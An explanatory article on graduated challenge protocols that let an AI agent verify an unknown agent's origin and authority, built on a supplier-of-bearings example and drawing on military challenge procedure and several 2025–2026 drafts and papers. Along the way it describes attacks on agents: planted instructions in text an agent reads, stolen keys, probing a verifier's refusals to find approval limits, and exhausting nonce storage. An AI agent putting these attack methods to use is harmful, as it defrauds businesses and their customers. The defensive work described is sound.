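# How AI agents can challenge unknown agents to prove their origin and authority

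## What an agent needs to establish about a stranger

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks by operating other software. It can read a catalogue, send a message or place an order, often without a person approving each step. Businesses have begun to use agents both to buy and to sell, so an agent may get a request from another agent it has never dealt with. Before acting on the request, it has to establish where the request came from and who is responsible for it.

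Trade of this kind is still small and hard to measure. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that buy and sell, cites over $3 million in agent-to-agent transactions on one platform, with no escrow or verification. The figure is unaudited and comes from people proposing a standard to fill that gap. The survey focuses mainly on agents that spend money within a general policy while humans check occasionally or don't review individual transactions at all.

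Suppose a supplier of industrial bearings uses an agent to answer enquiries. An unknown agent claims to buy for a named manufacturer and asks for a quotation, then for the supplier's confidential prices for that manufacturer. An hour later it places an order for €40,000, with payment due in sixty days. The supplier's agent is the verifier, the party that asks for proof and decides what to allow. The unknown agent is the claimant. If its claim is true, the manufacturer is its principal, the organisation it acts for.

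The order raises several separate questions. Who operates the other agent? It might be the manufacturer, a purchasing firm the manufacturer hired, or a thief with a rented server. Which software is the agent, and which model does it use? Who authorised it to buy, and does that permission cover an order of this size on credit? The operator, software and model make up the agent's origin, and the permission and its limits make up its authority. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. The manufacturer may run the agent but never have allowed it to order on credit, and a fraudster can use a reputable developer's model.

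### Four kinds of identity

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) divides an AI agent's identity into model, agent, workload and delegated identity, because it argues that conflating them leads to solutions that do not fit the problem.

A model's identity consists of its weights (the numbers that training produced), its architecture and its training history. Two copies of the same weights have the same model identity, whoever runs them. The closest thing to an identity document is the model card, in which a developer describes the training data and test results, but nothing in the card proves that the model answering is the one it describes.

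An agent's identity comes from its configuration, which includes its standing instructions, persona, available tools and assigned credentials. All of these can change. Otsuka and colleagues locate most identity-related weaknesses in the configuration, since an attacker can plant instructions in text the agent reads, or steal its credentials, without changing the model.

A workload identity refers to one running process, on one machine, under one cloud account. Infrastructure software checks some properties of the process and issues it a short-lived certificate. A single configuration may run as thousands of processes at once, and the certificates tell them apart. Otsuka and colleagues write that the certificate authenticates "the container and not the content", so it doesn't establish what the process will do next.

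Delegated identity rests on what a principal has authorised. A signed grant, such as an access token, can record that authorisation. Any of the other three kinds of identity can carry such a grant. When one agent passes its permission to another, the permission should only become narrower.

The kinds of identity in the scheme do not match the supplier's questions one to one. Model and agent identity cover the software, and delegated identity covers the permission and its limits, but no kind is specific to the operator. A workload certificate comes closest, but it identifies a cloud account rather than a company, so somebody the supplier trusts has to vouch for the connection between them. Many organisations are not yet able to supply even that. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which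 are in effect passwords for software and cannot show which agent used them.

### From the sentry's password to a signed reply

Military guard procedure already covers most of what an agent needs to establish about a stranger. Under the U.S. Army's *Guard Duty* (1971), in force until *Guard Duty* (2017) replaced it, a guard halts the stranger, gives a secret challenge word and expects the matching password. The guard must be satisfied both that strangers are who they claim to be and that they have a right to pass. At a post that is not vital, a reasonable answer from someone who does not look suspicious is normally enough. An inspecting officer can also test the guard with a third secret word, to which the guard must give the right reply. According to the unofficial Army Study Guide, the two speak quietly so that nobody overhears, and a guard who doubts a visitor's authority detains the visitor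 even after a correct password.

Proving knowledge of a password gives it away. Public-key cryptography removes this weakness. Each party generates two large, mathematically related numbers, keeps one (the private key) secret, and shares the other (the public key) with anyone. No known method lets an ordinary computer derive the private key from a well-chosen public key in any useful time. The owner can use the private key to compute a digital signature, a number that depends on the key and the exact message. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the message, and the check fails if even one digit of the message changes.

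In the supplier's case a challenge and a signed reply might run as follows.

1. The claimant sends a credential. This is a statement that the holder of public key *K* is a purchasing agent of the manufacturer, with an expiry date and the signature of an issuer, the party that vouches for it.
2. The verifier tests the issuer's signature with the issuer's own public key, which it must already have from a source it trusts. It also checks the date, and whether the issuer has withdrawn the credential. So far only the statement has passed a test. A credential is a file, and a thief can copy a file.
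3. The verifier draws a nonce *N*, a random value that it will use once, and sends it over. With 128 random bits there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so nobody can guess the next one.
4. The claimant assembles a message *m* from *N*, the supplier's name and the text of the order, computes the signature *s* = Sign(*k*, *m*) with its private key *k*, and returns *s*.
5. The verifier assembles *m* for itself and computes Verify(*K*, *m*, *s*). If the result is "true", somebody with the use of *k* made the signature, and made it after the verifier sent *N*. A recording of yesterday's reply would contain yesterday's nonce and fail.

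The exchange proves that someone controlled a key at a certain moment, but not that the issuer was careful. An attacker who has stolen the key, or who can get its owner to sign the nonce, will pass.

Security engineers distinguish between authentication, verification of a claim, and authorisation. Authentication establishes that the party currently communicating controls key *K*. Verification of a claim establishes that a statement about that party is true, for instance that the manufacturer operates it, and the issuer's signature on such a claim is only as trustworthy as the issuer. Authorisation is the decision about what the party may do. In a sale, it covers two separate acts. The manufacturer gives its agent authority to buy, and the supplier decides whether to let that agent see confidential prices or buy on credit. The supplier can still refuse even when a perfect credential proves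 the agent's authority to buy.

### Why one test will not do

A verifier can accept a deceptive agent (false acceptance) or refuse an honest one (false refusal). For a given kind of evidence, a stricter test usually reduces false acceptances but increases false refusals, because some honest agents have lost their credentials, let them expire, or never had the right ones.

Some invented figures show what this does to a single fixed test. Suppose that the supplier gets 100,000 requests for quotations and 1,000 orders on credit, and that one claimant in a hundred is deceptive in each group. A light test, say whether the company exists and the reply address belongs to it, stops half of the deceivers and no honest buyer. A strict test, with a fresh signature and proof of the buyer's spending limit, stops 99% of the deceivers but also 10% of honest buyers, who cannot produce the papers. A wasted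 quotation costs €5 and a lost enquiry €50; a fraudulent order costs €40,000 and a lost order €1,000. The cost for each group is then

cost = *D* × *a* × *L* + *H* × *r* × *V*,

where *D* and *H* are the numbers of deceptive and honest claimants, *a* and *r* the rates of false acceptance and false refusal, *L* the loss from one deceiver and *V* the value of one honest buyer's business.

| Policy | Quotations | Credit orders | Total |
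|---|---|---|---|
| Light test for everything | €2,500 | €200,000 | €202,500 |
| Strict test for everything | €495,050 | €103,000 | €598,050 |
| Light for quotations, strict for credit | €2,500 | €103,000 | €105,500 |

The light test is too weak for credit orders, and the strict test costs more than the fraud it prevents because it drives away many people who only want a price. Even under the mixed policy, €99,000 of the €105,500 loss comes from honest buyers who could not produce credentials, so the supplier might gain more by making credentials easy to get than by making the test stricter. The calculation leaves out the cost of running the tests and assumes that deceivers make up a fixed share of each group. In practice, deceivers choose their targets and would presumably concentrate on credit orders.

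A graduated challenge protocol builds the mixed policy into the exchange. It consists of an ordered series of challenge levels, each requiring stronger or different proof, and an escalation rule that determines whether the verifier accepts, refuses, limits access or asks for more. The rule considers what is at stake in the request and what doubts remain after the answers so far. The supplier's agent might send list prices to anyone with a plausible company name, ask for a signed reply before disclosing confidential prices, and ask for proof of delegated authority up to €40,000 before shipping on credit. If the delivery address looks odd, it might ask for that proof earlier, or call a number it already had on file for the manufacturer.

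Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of trust and permissions in agents, give a similar idea a formula. They object to the common practice of checking a program once, when it logs in, and letting it keep a fixed set of privileges afterwards. An agent with permission to read email can summarise meeting notes or pick out password-reset links, depending on what text it has just taken in. They would have the system compute a safety margin for each action:

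margin = (*T*<sub>B</sub> × *T*<sub>I</sub>) / *R*,

where *T*<sub>B</sub> is the trust placed in the agent's picture of the world, *T*<sub>I</sub> the trust placed in its intention, and *R* the damage that the action could do. At or above a high threshold the action goes ahead; between that and a lower one the system asks a human; below the lower one it refuses. Since the two kinds of trust multiply, plenty of one cannot make up for almost none of the other.

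Shi and colleagues wrote the rule for supervising an agent's actions, not for challenging strangers, but it also works here if the verifier has more options in the middle range than asking a human. The verifier can give the claimant a harder challenge, and a good answer raises the numerator. It can also offer less, for example by requiring advance payment for the same bearings, which lowers the denominator. The verifier must still estimate the numbers in the formula, and a claimant who is good at sounding trustworthy may try to influence those estimates.

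Even a thorough examination of the stranger's software may not tell the supplier whether the agent will stay within its permissions. Shi and colleagues prove that no checker can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break a given set of permissions. If a perfect checker existed, one could build an agent that simulates an arbitrary program and carries out a forbidden deletion if the simulation ever ends. Checking that agent would reveal whether the program ends, which would solve the halting problem, and no algorithm can do that in general. Because the proof concerns arbitrary agents and perfect checkers, it does not rule out a useful check on a particular agent, and a verifier can still judge each request as it arrives. But harmless-looking steps can prepare a harmful one, as the survey also points out. For example, an agent might request a quotation, then confidential prices,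 and then place an order on credit.

### When nobody answers

A claimant may also not reply. On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with some 290 people aboard. The airliner had not answered repeated radio challenges. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) gives the wording of the challenges, which escalated within about two minutes from a request to state intentions, to a request to remain clear, to a warning of "defensive measures".

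Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that the pilot was probably not monitoring the civilian distress frequency during the busy climb, and that such warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. He wrote that nobody can know whether an aircraft has heard a challenge unless it replies or turns away.

The ship also used identification friend or foe, in which a transponder on the aircraft answers a radio signal with a code. The airliner sent only a civilian code. A crew member wrongly attributed a military code to the airliner. That code could have come from an aircraft on the ground at the airfield the airliner had just left.

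Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, nevertheless called the airliner's failure to monitor the frequency and respond "significantly negligent". Its silence was some evidence. Of the 150 challenges that American ships in the Gulf issued in the month before, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. But two airliners are too few to show how often an innocent one fails to answer. Answering was also risky. That June, a British Airways flight obeyed another American warship's instruction to turn and had a near miss with a civilian aircraft.

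An honest purchasing agent may also fail to answer a challenge for ordinary reasons. It may not support the challenge's format, a message may have been lost, or its operator may forbid it to disclose its model. The captain of the Vincennes had less than five minutes to decide, but a supplier's agent can usually wait. Without proof, the supplier's agent can withhold credit and continue to quote list prices, without treating the stranger as a fraud.

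## How published protocols escalate from a claim to proof

To run a graduated protocol, the supplier's agent must know which challenges it can issue, how much evidence a correct answer to each provides, and what to allow in return. No published protocol specifies all of this, so the six levels below combine, for the bearings order, designs that each cover some of the levels.

| Level | What the verifier asks for | What a correct answer shows | Cost | Access it unlocks |
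|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-description | Company name, purpose, reply address | Only that the claimant has committed itself to a story the verifier can check | Almost nothing | List prices |
| 2. Key possession | A signature over a fresh nonce | The same key holder is present from one message to the next, under whatever name | One more exchange of messages | A reserved quotation, with a limit on requests per key |
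| 3. Credential | A statement by a trusted issuer that links the key to the manufacturer | The issuer vouches that the manufacturer operates the agent | Enrolment with the issuer beforehand; checks on expiry and withdrawal | Confidential prices |
| 4. Authority for the exact action | A signed grant that covers these goods, this sum and these terms | The principal, or somebody with its signing key, allowed this order | The manufacturer's systems or staff must issue a grant | Credit up to the limit in the grant |
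| 5. Running software | Attestation, signed evidence of which program the machine is running | The claimant runs a program the supplier has approved | Suitable hardware; the operator reveals what it runs | Repeat orders without individual review |
| 6. Separate confirmation | The supplier calls a number it already had for the manufacturer | A person at the manufacturer stands by the order, even if a thief holds the agent's key | Minutes or days of staff time on both sides | Orders above the usual limit or to a new address |

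The levels are roughly in order of increasing effort, but not of strength, because they check different things. An agent can present a genuine grant for €40,000 while following instructions planted in an email. The escalation rule should therefore be to choose the challenge that addresses the open doubt, even if that means skipping levels. Attestation, for instance, would not explain an odd delivery address.

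All the answers must also be about the same claimant. If the credential names key *K* and the grant names a different key, two parties may have combined their documents. The supplier can rule this out by accepting only credentials and grants that name *K*, and by requiring a fresh signature made with *K* each time.

AAuth, a protocol for agents that want access to a service, comes close to part of this ladder. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) describes it as "progressive authentication from abuse prevention to full authorization". The service refuses a request with HTTP status 401, the web's code for missing authentication, and states what the agent must provide. The first requirement Hardt lists is a pseudonym, for which the agent signs its request with a key that it encloses. Tokens tie the agent's key to the server behind the agent, or to identity claims and an authorisation for one particular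 service. The July 2026 version sets out four modes of access, up to a federated arrangement of four parties.

AAuth is an Internet-Draft, a working document posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. A draft lapses after six months unless its author renews or replaces it, and posting one does not mean the IETF endorses it. The July version of AAuth still listed its working group as "TBD".

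### Credentials disclosed in turn

A buyer also takes a risk, because a stranger who asks for its credit reference may only be posing as a supplier. *Automated Trust Negotiation* (Winsborough, Seamons and Jones, 2000) describes how two software agents can take turns disclosing credentials, so that each disclosure allows the next. Every credential has an access policy, which lists what the other party must show before the owner reveals it. The service the client wants has the same kind of policy.

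In their model, a negotiation is a sequence of disclosures *C*<sub>0</sub>, *C*<sub>1</sub>, …, *C*<sub>m</sub>. The client makes the even-numbered disclosures and the server the odd-numbered ones. *C*<sub>0</sub> may contain only credentials that anyone may see. After that, a party may include a credential in *C*<sub>i+1</sub> only if *C*<sub>i</sub> satisfies that credential's policy. The negotiation succeeds once a client disclosure satisfies the service's policy.

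Under what Winsborough and colleagues call the eager strategy, each agent sends every credential that the other's last message unlocked. The client gives up when the server's message repeats an earlier one or unlocks nothing more. If the client holds *c* credentials and the server *s*, the exchange takes at most

2 × min(*c* + 1, *s* + 1)

messages. Each side's disclosures have to keep growing for the exchange to continue, and a growing series of sets drawn from *n* credentials has at most *n* + 1 members. Winsborough and colleagues also prove that the eager strategy succeeds whenever any order of disclosure would. The price is that the agents hand over credentials that may have nothing to do with the request.

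In their parsimonious strategy, the client and server at first exchange only requests. The server sends its policy. The client works out which of its credentials would satisfy that policy and requests whatever the server must show before the client will disclose them. The server treats the client's request in the same way. Eventually one of them may receive a request that it can meet with credentials it shows to anyone. The negotiation is then certain to succeed, and the agents disclose credentials in the reverse order of the requests, each time disclosing only what the next step needs. If no such request arrives within the first 2 × (*c* + 1) requests, the agents should stop, and neither has disclosed a credential.

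In one worked example, which resembles the supplier's case, a small manufacturer wants to ship five tons from Hong Kong to Vancouver with a carrier that does not know it. The carrier requires new customers to have a good business reputation, a delivery contract and a warehouse lease that match the route, and enough credit to cover the charge. The manufacturer will show its membership of a business organisation to anyone, its credit credential only to reputable firms, and its contract only to reputable carriers.

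The eager strategy takes six stages for this negotiation and the parsimonious one takes eight. Both end up disclosing the same credentials. With the eager strategy, the manufacturer reveals its credit line as soon as the other party shows a good reputation, before seeing any evidence that that party is a carrier. The parsimonious strategy has it wait until it has seen the carrier's references and knows that the negotiation will succeed.

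Trust negotiation works only with monotonic policies, in which showing more credentials never reduces a party's access. Claimants choose what to show and would withhold a credential that recorded an unpaid debt, so the verifier has to look up unfavorable information itself. Working out the counter-requests can also be slow, because the general method lists every set of credentials that would satisfy a request, and there can be very many.

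The two agents also need compatible strategies, which strangers may not have. *Interoperable strategies in automated trust negotiation* reports that no two previously proposed strategies would work together. The paper defines a large family of strategies and proves that two parties who each choose from it can negotiate as well as if they had chosen the same one. Winsborough and colleagues built a prototype, but their design is research rather than a standard.

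### Refusals that name the missing proof

Newer designs for the web focus mainly on how a service refuses a request. The refusal lists what the claimant must provide. Much of this work extends OAuth, the standard framework in which an authorisation server issues tokens that let software act on a user's behalf.

RFC 9470, which the IETF published in 2023 as a proposed standard, adds a step-up challenge to OAuth. If the user's login was too weak or too old, the service rejects the client's token with an error code for that problem and the login strength or maximum age it requires. The client takes these requirements to the authorisation server, which has the user log in again and issues a new token that records how and when they did so. The client retries with the new token, and the service checks the record against its requirements. This can show that an employee of the manufacturer logged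 in five minutes ago with a hardware key, but not that she approved this order.

Two OAuth drafts cover more of the steps from claim to proof. In *Txn Challenge* (2026), the client takes a challenge about one exact operation to the authorisation server. The server obtains any approval the operation needs, for instance from an organisational authority, and issues a token that describes what the approver allowed. The token is proof of authority for that exact operation. *OAuth Client Challenge Protocol* (2026) lets the authorisation server itself issue the challenge, by interrupting a token request to demand a credential or proof that the client holds a key. Neither draft has the standing of RFC 9470.

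The two best-known protocols for agents also let a service ask for more permission partway through. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025 to let agents give each other tasks. A2A uses OAuth to authenticate agents, and its "auth-required" state pauses a task while the client obtains another credential outside the A2A exchange.

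Under MCP's November 2025 revision, the tool server rejects a request that lacks permission with an "insufficient scope" error listing the missing permissions. The client then requests a token that includes them from the authorisation server and tries again. A scope is usually a broad category, such as permission to place orders. Neither the error-and-retry exchange nor the scope by itself ties the new permission to one order with one price and delivery address.

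*An Authorization Evidence Challenge for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) centres its design on that tie. Schrock calls the challenge "a refusal with information". In the bearings example, it would work as follows.

1. The claimant proposes the order, and the supplier's agent refuses because no current approval came with it.
2. The supplier's agent writes the order in a fixed format, with the goods, quantity, price, payment terms and delivery address, and computes a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint, and changing any detail of the order would change it.
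3. The supplier's agent sends the claimant the hash, a nonce of at least 128 random bits, the name of the party that should answer, the evidence it requires and an expiry time.
4. The claimant checks that the challenge comes from the supplier and is meant for the claimant. It then collects the evidence and returns it.
5. The supplier's agent computes the hash again from the order now on the table. If the hashes match, it marks the nonce as used, and only then examines the evidence.
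6. It accepts the evidence only if every required item passes, and then applies its own policy as it stands at that moment.

In Schrock's example, the required evidence is a receipt for a human approval, no more than 300 seconds old and confirmed as still valid, and the challenge expires after 15 minutes. Suppose an attacker gets a purchasing manager to approve an order to the factory and then changes the address to a rented warehouse. The changed order's hash does not match the approved one, so the approval is useless. But if the format leaves out the delivery address, both orders have the same hash, so the change goes undetected. Schrock therefore requires the format to cover every detail that could change the decision or its effect.

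A failed answer uses up the nonce. The supplier's agent may then issue a new challenge, which must normally repeat the full list of requirements, and the number of automatic repeats must be finite. Passing the challenge does not guarantee that the order will go through. The system that executes the order must check it again, since somebody could change it after the challenge. The evidence also cannot replace an OAuth grant where the supplier's policy requires one.

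Schrock works for a company called EMILIA Protocol and submitted the draft independently, to be published as an informational document rather than a standard. The 10 August 2026 version is the eighth, counting from 00. Schrock's team wrote a reference implementation and a separate test program that checks 114 small scenarios, but Schrock notes that neither is an independent implementation or an audit of a deployed system.

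### Proof from a credential manager

In June 2026 the identity company Proof launched x401, which lets any website demand credentials from an agent. The specification, *x401* by Buchner and Agarwal, has the verifier write the request for proof and recommends that the verifier sign it. The verifier sends the request in a header of its web response. The agent must not alter the request and passes it to a credential manager, software that holds credentials for a person or organisation, such as a wallet app, a browser or a remote service. The holder authorises the disclosure, and the agent repeats its original web request with the result attached.

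The verifier then checks that the result contains the nonce it issued, that the credential manager addressed the result to it, and that the credentials meet the request. It also decides for itself whether to trust the issuer and whether the credential is still valid. If any check fails, it returns an error. If everything passes and the service costs money, it requests payment separately with HTTP status 402.

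In x401, a service sets its proof requirements separately for each route, meaning an operation at a web address. The supplier could require no proof for list prices, a company credential for confidential prices, and further proof for placing orders. The agent can exchange its proof for a short-lived token to avoid repeating it. In the specification's example, the token lasts 300 seconds. The token works on another route only if the earlier proof covers what that route requires. Otherwise, the verifier should issue a new challenge.

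Proof's x401 specification makes evidence of delegation optional, and the result of a proof is not by itself bound to the agent that delivers it. This is weaker than the binding of identity and authorisation that Proof claimed in its launch announcement, which Help Net Security published as *Proof’s x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization*. In an earlier version, the agent composed the request to the credential manager and identified itself in it. In version 0.2.0, the verifier composes the request instead, and any link to the agent is optional.

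This may be enough for a consumer who clicks a link in a chat window to prove her age, but it leaves a gap for the supplier. A purchasing manager's proof that she works for the manufacturer does not by itself show that the agent with the order belongs to her. Buchner and Agarwal suggest several ways to close this gap. In one, Web Bot Auth, the agent signs each web request, including the attached proof, with a published key. They warn that this identifies the calling service but does not prove that a user delegated anything to it.

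The specification is still a draft from Proof and the payments company Circle, although its reviewers include people from Okta, OpenAI and Visa. Help Net Security reported that Proof would submit it to a working group of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards.

### Escalation by score

The protocols so far tell a claimant what is missing but largely leave the escalation rule to the verifier's own policy. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, write one down. Their concern is narrower than the supplier's. They want a web service to tell agents that use a language model from simple scripts, which can flood it with junk at almost no cost. Their AgentScore expresses the service's confidence that a client is an agent:

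- *S* = 100 if the client has passed an active challenge or presented a verified declaration that it is an agent;
- *S* = 100 × *p* if it has done neither but the service has observed enough of its behaviour, where *p* is the probability of "agent" that a statistical classifier assigns;
- *S* is undefined otherwise.

The service sets a threshold *τ*<sub>o</sub> for each operation *o*. It allows the operation exactly when the score *S* ≥ *τ*<sub>o</sub> and the client passes the service's ordinary identity and permission checks. If the score is too low or undefined, the service may refuse, or it may issue an active challenge and then reconsider. The challenge is a question about a long passage of text, which should be easy for a language model to answer and hard for a simple script.

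With invented thresholds of 60 for a quotation and 90 for an order, a claimant whose behaviour gives *p* = 0.72 gets its quotation at once. When it tries to place an order, the supplier's agent sends it a passage to read and a question to answer. A correct answer raises the score to 100, but the rule also requires the claimant to have authority to buy on credit, whatever its score.

However, the formula does not weigh evidence. One correct answer raises a client's score to 100 whether it started at 2 or 72, however suspicious the client's earlier behaviour was. A solved reading exercise also counts as much as a signed declaration. A supplier that used the rule to check origin or authority would need separate scores, or it would accept proof of one thing as proof of another. Xu and Li present the combined policy as a proposal and evaluate its two sources of evidence, the challenge and the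 classifier, separately.

### Challenges that reveal the policy

A refusal that gives its reason can also help a fraudster. Suppose the supplier requires human approval for orders above some limit, and a fraudster knows only that the limit is one of the 1,000 multiples of €100 up to €100,000. By proposing an order in the middle of the range, checking whether the refusal mentions approval, and halving the range each time, the fraudster can find the limit in at most ten requests and then place orders just below it.

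Schrock recommends disclosing only what the claimant needs to correct its request. If stating the requirements would reveal sensitive roles or controls, the verifier should authenticate the claimant first or send a generic refusal. Schrock also cautions that a hash does not hide an order if there are few possible orders, because anyone who sees the hash can compute the hashes of likely orders and compare.

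Vague refusals also cause problems. An honest agent that learns only that its evidence is insufficient doesn't know whether to fetch a newer receipt or a different credential, and the supplier loses the sale. In trust negotiation, the verifier sends its policy so that the client can pick out the right credentials without showing irrelevant ones. Buchner and Agarwal go further in x401, where the request can list the issuers that the verifier accepts, so an agent without a suitable credential can find out where to get one.

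The ladder allows a compromise in which the supplier reveals its policy in stages. The supplier tells anyone who asks that confidential prices require a company credential, but it explains what an order on credit requires only to claimants that have shown such a credential. A fraudster can still search for the limit, but only with a credential, and the supplier can count the attempts made under each one. Counting attempts per key would achieve little, since a fraudster can generate a new key for every request.

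### Challenges that extract private information

A fake supplier can use challenges to collect information from honest buyers. It might invite orders and demand credit references and spending limits without ever selling anything. Winsborough and colleagues protect each credential with its own policy, so the supplier must prove itself before the buyer's agent reveals it.

Under the parsimonious strategy, though, an agent's requests can suggest which credentials its owner has. Suppose an owner shows a credential containing medical information only to doctors and the staff of health insurers. If a stranger asks for it and the owner's agent responds by asking for proof that the stranger is a doctor, that response suggests that the owner has such a credential, even though the agent hasn't disclosed any. The agent could make the same counter-request whether or not it holds the credential, but it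 would then start some negotiations that cannot succeed. Under the eager strategy, an agent avoids this leak by revealing nothing about a credential until the other party satisfies the credential's policy, but it then sends the credential whether or not anybody needs it.

Schrock requires a claimant to authenticate the verifier and check that the challenge is addressed to the claimant before disclosing evidence. A challenge may contain hints about where to obtain missing evidence. Schrock treats these hints as untrusted even when the verifier is genuine, because a compromised verifier could direct the claimant to an attacker's server or to an address inside the claimant's own network that outsiders cannot reach.

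In x401, a signed request lets the credential manager establish who is asking. An unsigned request ties the answer only to a nonce and, if a browser is involved, to the website that made the request. If an intermediary relays an unsigned request, the answer is tied only to the nonce. The specification also lets a verifier announce in advance that it will ask for payment, so that a user who is unwilling to pay can decline before revealing her identity.

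Proof's credentials allow selective disclosure. According to Help Net Security, holders can prove that they are over a certain age, or are authorised to represent an organisation, without showing the complete identity record. A buyer could use the same technique to prove that its spending limit is at least €40,000 without revealing the limit. But a verifier that is allowed to ask again with other figures can narrow down the limit by repeatedly halving the possible range, just as a fraudster can with the supplier's policy. The buyer's agent therefore has to remember what it has proved to each supplier and refuse to answer questions that are unnecessary for the current order.

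### Claimants that exhaust the verifier

If a verifier stores every nonce until the answer arrives, an attacker can fill its storage by starting exchanges and never finishing them. Suppose the supplier's agent has room for 10,000 open challenges, each valid for 15 minutes. An attacker can keep it full by sending about 11 requests a second. If challenges were valid for only one minute, the attacker would need about 167 a second. But a manufacturer often cannot get a manager's approval within a minute, so a limit that short would also shut out honest buyers.

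Buchner and Agarwal let the verifier avoid storing the route, policy and expiry time. It can pack them into the nonce itself, in a protected form, and recover them when the nonce comes back. Schrock allows a similar method but points out that the verifier still has to record each nonce when an answer first arrives, or a claimant could use the same answer twice. Copies of the verifier on different machines must share one authoritative record, because separate records would let the same answer pass on two machines.

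Schrock sets strict rules for when the verifier's record of nonces runs out of space. The verifier must not delete a live nonce to make room for a new one. It must reserve the space and mark the nonce as used in a single step, so that two simultaneous answers cannot both take the last place. When the record is full, the verifier refuses without examining the evidence or listing what is missing, because otherwise an attacker could overload it to learn its policy. These rules prevent overload from admitting anyone improperly, but they also let an attacker who fills the record block every honest buyer until the challenges expire. Schrock recommends separate limits for each authenticated claimant, which help only where an attacker cannot easily obtain new identities. A credential from an issuer that charges for enrolment or checks companies carefully meets that condition better than a bare key.

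An attacker who controls a buyer's agent could also waste that buyer's chances by repeatedly giving bad answers on purpose, because an answer uses up the challenge even when the evidence is inadequate. If the verifier issued a new challenge after each failure, the approval would never come through. The limit on automatic repeats stops the loop, and the two companies then have to settle the matter another way, for example by telephone.

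An older defence, the client puzzle, makes the claimant do work first. Xu and Li describe how a server sends a computational problem that is hard to solve but easy to check, and commits resources to a connection only after receiving a valid solution. Their own reading challenge also requires more work from the claimant than from the verifier. The verifier needs about a third of a millisecond to generate a challenge and check the answer. The claimant uses an average of 1,647 tokens (the units of text by which providers bill for language models), and the eight models they tested had median response times of 1.4 to 6.1 seconds.

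Honest agents must also use tokens to pass a challenge, and an attacker may be able to spread those tokens over many requests. Xu and Li note that a client can use a model to pass one challenge and then let a script perform the operations that the pass permits. If a pass covers 1,000 requests, the average falls to under two tokens per request. More frequent challenges would increase token use for both attackers and honest agents.

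The imbalance reverses if the verifier uses a language model to read what claimants write. A script can then produce long explanations at almost no cost, while the supplier pays for every token its agent reads. Ordinary code can check a message's size, format, signature and expiry date before the model processes it. Schrock requires limits of this kind before any expensive check, and the reference implementation rejects challenges larger than 65,536 bytes. Schrock also has verifiers spread out retries. A verifier may refuse many honest agents at once because of an outdated policy, and precise instructions for correcting their requests could bring them all back in the same second. A challenge can therefore state the earliest time for a new attempt and ask each agent to add a random delay, up to 20 seconds in the draft's example.

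## Proving origin with keys, credentials and attested software

The supplier's agent can test an unknown agent's origin with signed nonces, credentials and attestation. Designs from 2025 and 2026 combine these challenges for AI agents, and some include proofs that an impostor cannot pass them. The proofs depend on assumptions about keys, issuers and hardware, and a fraudster can get through if any of them is false.

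### A credential check followed by a working test

In *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one agent checks another's credentials and then gives it a small job to see whether it is working properly at that moment. The system uses decentralised identifiers (DIDs), a World Wide Web Consortium format. A DID is a string of text that points to a document containing its owner's public keys, and the owner can create one without a central registrar. AgentDID keeps these records on Ethereum, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain together.

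The manufacturer enrols its purchasing agent and generates two key pairs. The administrative key can change the DID's records, while the operational key signs the agent's everyday messages, so the agent never has to use the administrative key. An issuer then asks for the manufacturer's signed statement that the agent belongs to it, tests the tools the agent claims to have, and runs benchmarks. To check which model the agent uses, the issuer sends a prompt and checks the answer for a watermark, a statistical pattern that some models leave in their text. It then signs credentials that record the results. In the prototype, however, the issuer only fills in a stored template and signs it, and the experiments do not cover the watermark check.

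When the agent later contacts the supplier, the exchange runs as follows.

1. The supplier's agent sends a nonce.
2. The claimant puts the nonce and the relevant credentials into one document, called a presentation, and signs it with its operational key.
3. The supplier's agent looks up the claimant's DID, finds the current public key, and checks the signature and the nonce.
4. For each credential, it checks that the issuer is on its own list of trusted issuers, that the issuer's signature is valid, that the credential names this claimant, and that it has not expired.
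5. It sends a short text and a deadline. The claimant must summarise the text, get the current date with one tool and compute the text's hash with another.
6. If the two agents need to continue an earlier conversation, each computes a hash of everything they have said to each other. The claimant signs its hash, and the supplier's agent compares the two.

The list in step 4 has no check for a credential that the issuer withdrew early, which the supplier would have to add.

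Steps 5 and 6 are needed because a credential describes the agent on the day the issuer examined it. Since then it may have crashed, or lost a tool or its record of the conversation. A good answer in step 5 shows that whoever answered could do the job in time, but not that the credentialed model did the work, since a script can compute the hash and send the text to any other model for a summary. Xu and colleagues define readiness as behaviour the verifier can observe, so although they prove that nobody can fake it, any agent that produces the right output is ready by definition. The hash in step 6 covers only what the two agents said to each other, so it wouldn't change if an attacker planted instructions in the claimant's private memory.

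Xu and colleagues ran between one and fifty pairs of agents at once on a 24-core processor. A complete exchange took about 13.5 seconds however many pairs were running. The credential check took about 6.5 seconds of this, mostly waiting for the ledger, and the small job took about as long, mostly waiting for a commercial language model. Comparing the conversation hashes took less than a second. The agents completed 0.07 exchanges a second with one pair running and 3.25 with fifty.

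Fifty pairs that each finish an exchange every 13.5 seconds would complete 3.7 exchanges a second. The measured rate was about 12% lower, a small drop because the agents spend most of the time waiting. Fifty simultaneous checks did not overload the system, but the experiment did not establish how many would, and Xu and colleagues have millions of agents in mind. It also included no impostors, so it did not measure how often the system would accept one. A 13-second delay is too small to matter for a €40,000 order but would be long for a simple request such as a list price.

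### When both sides must prove themselves

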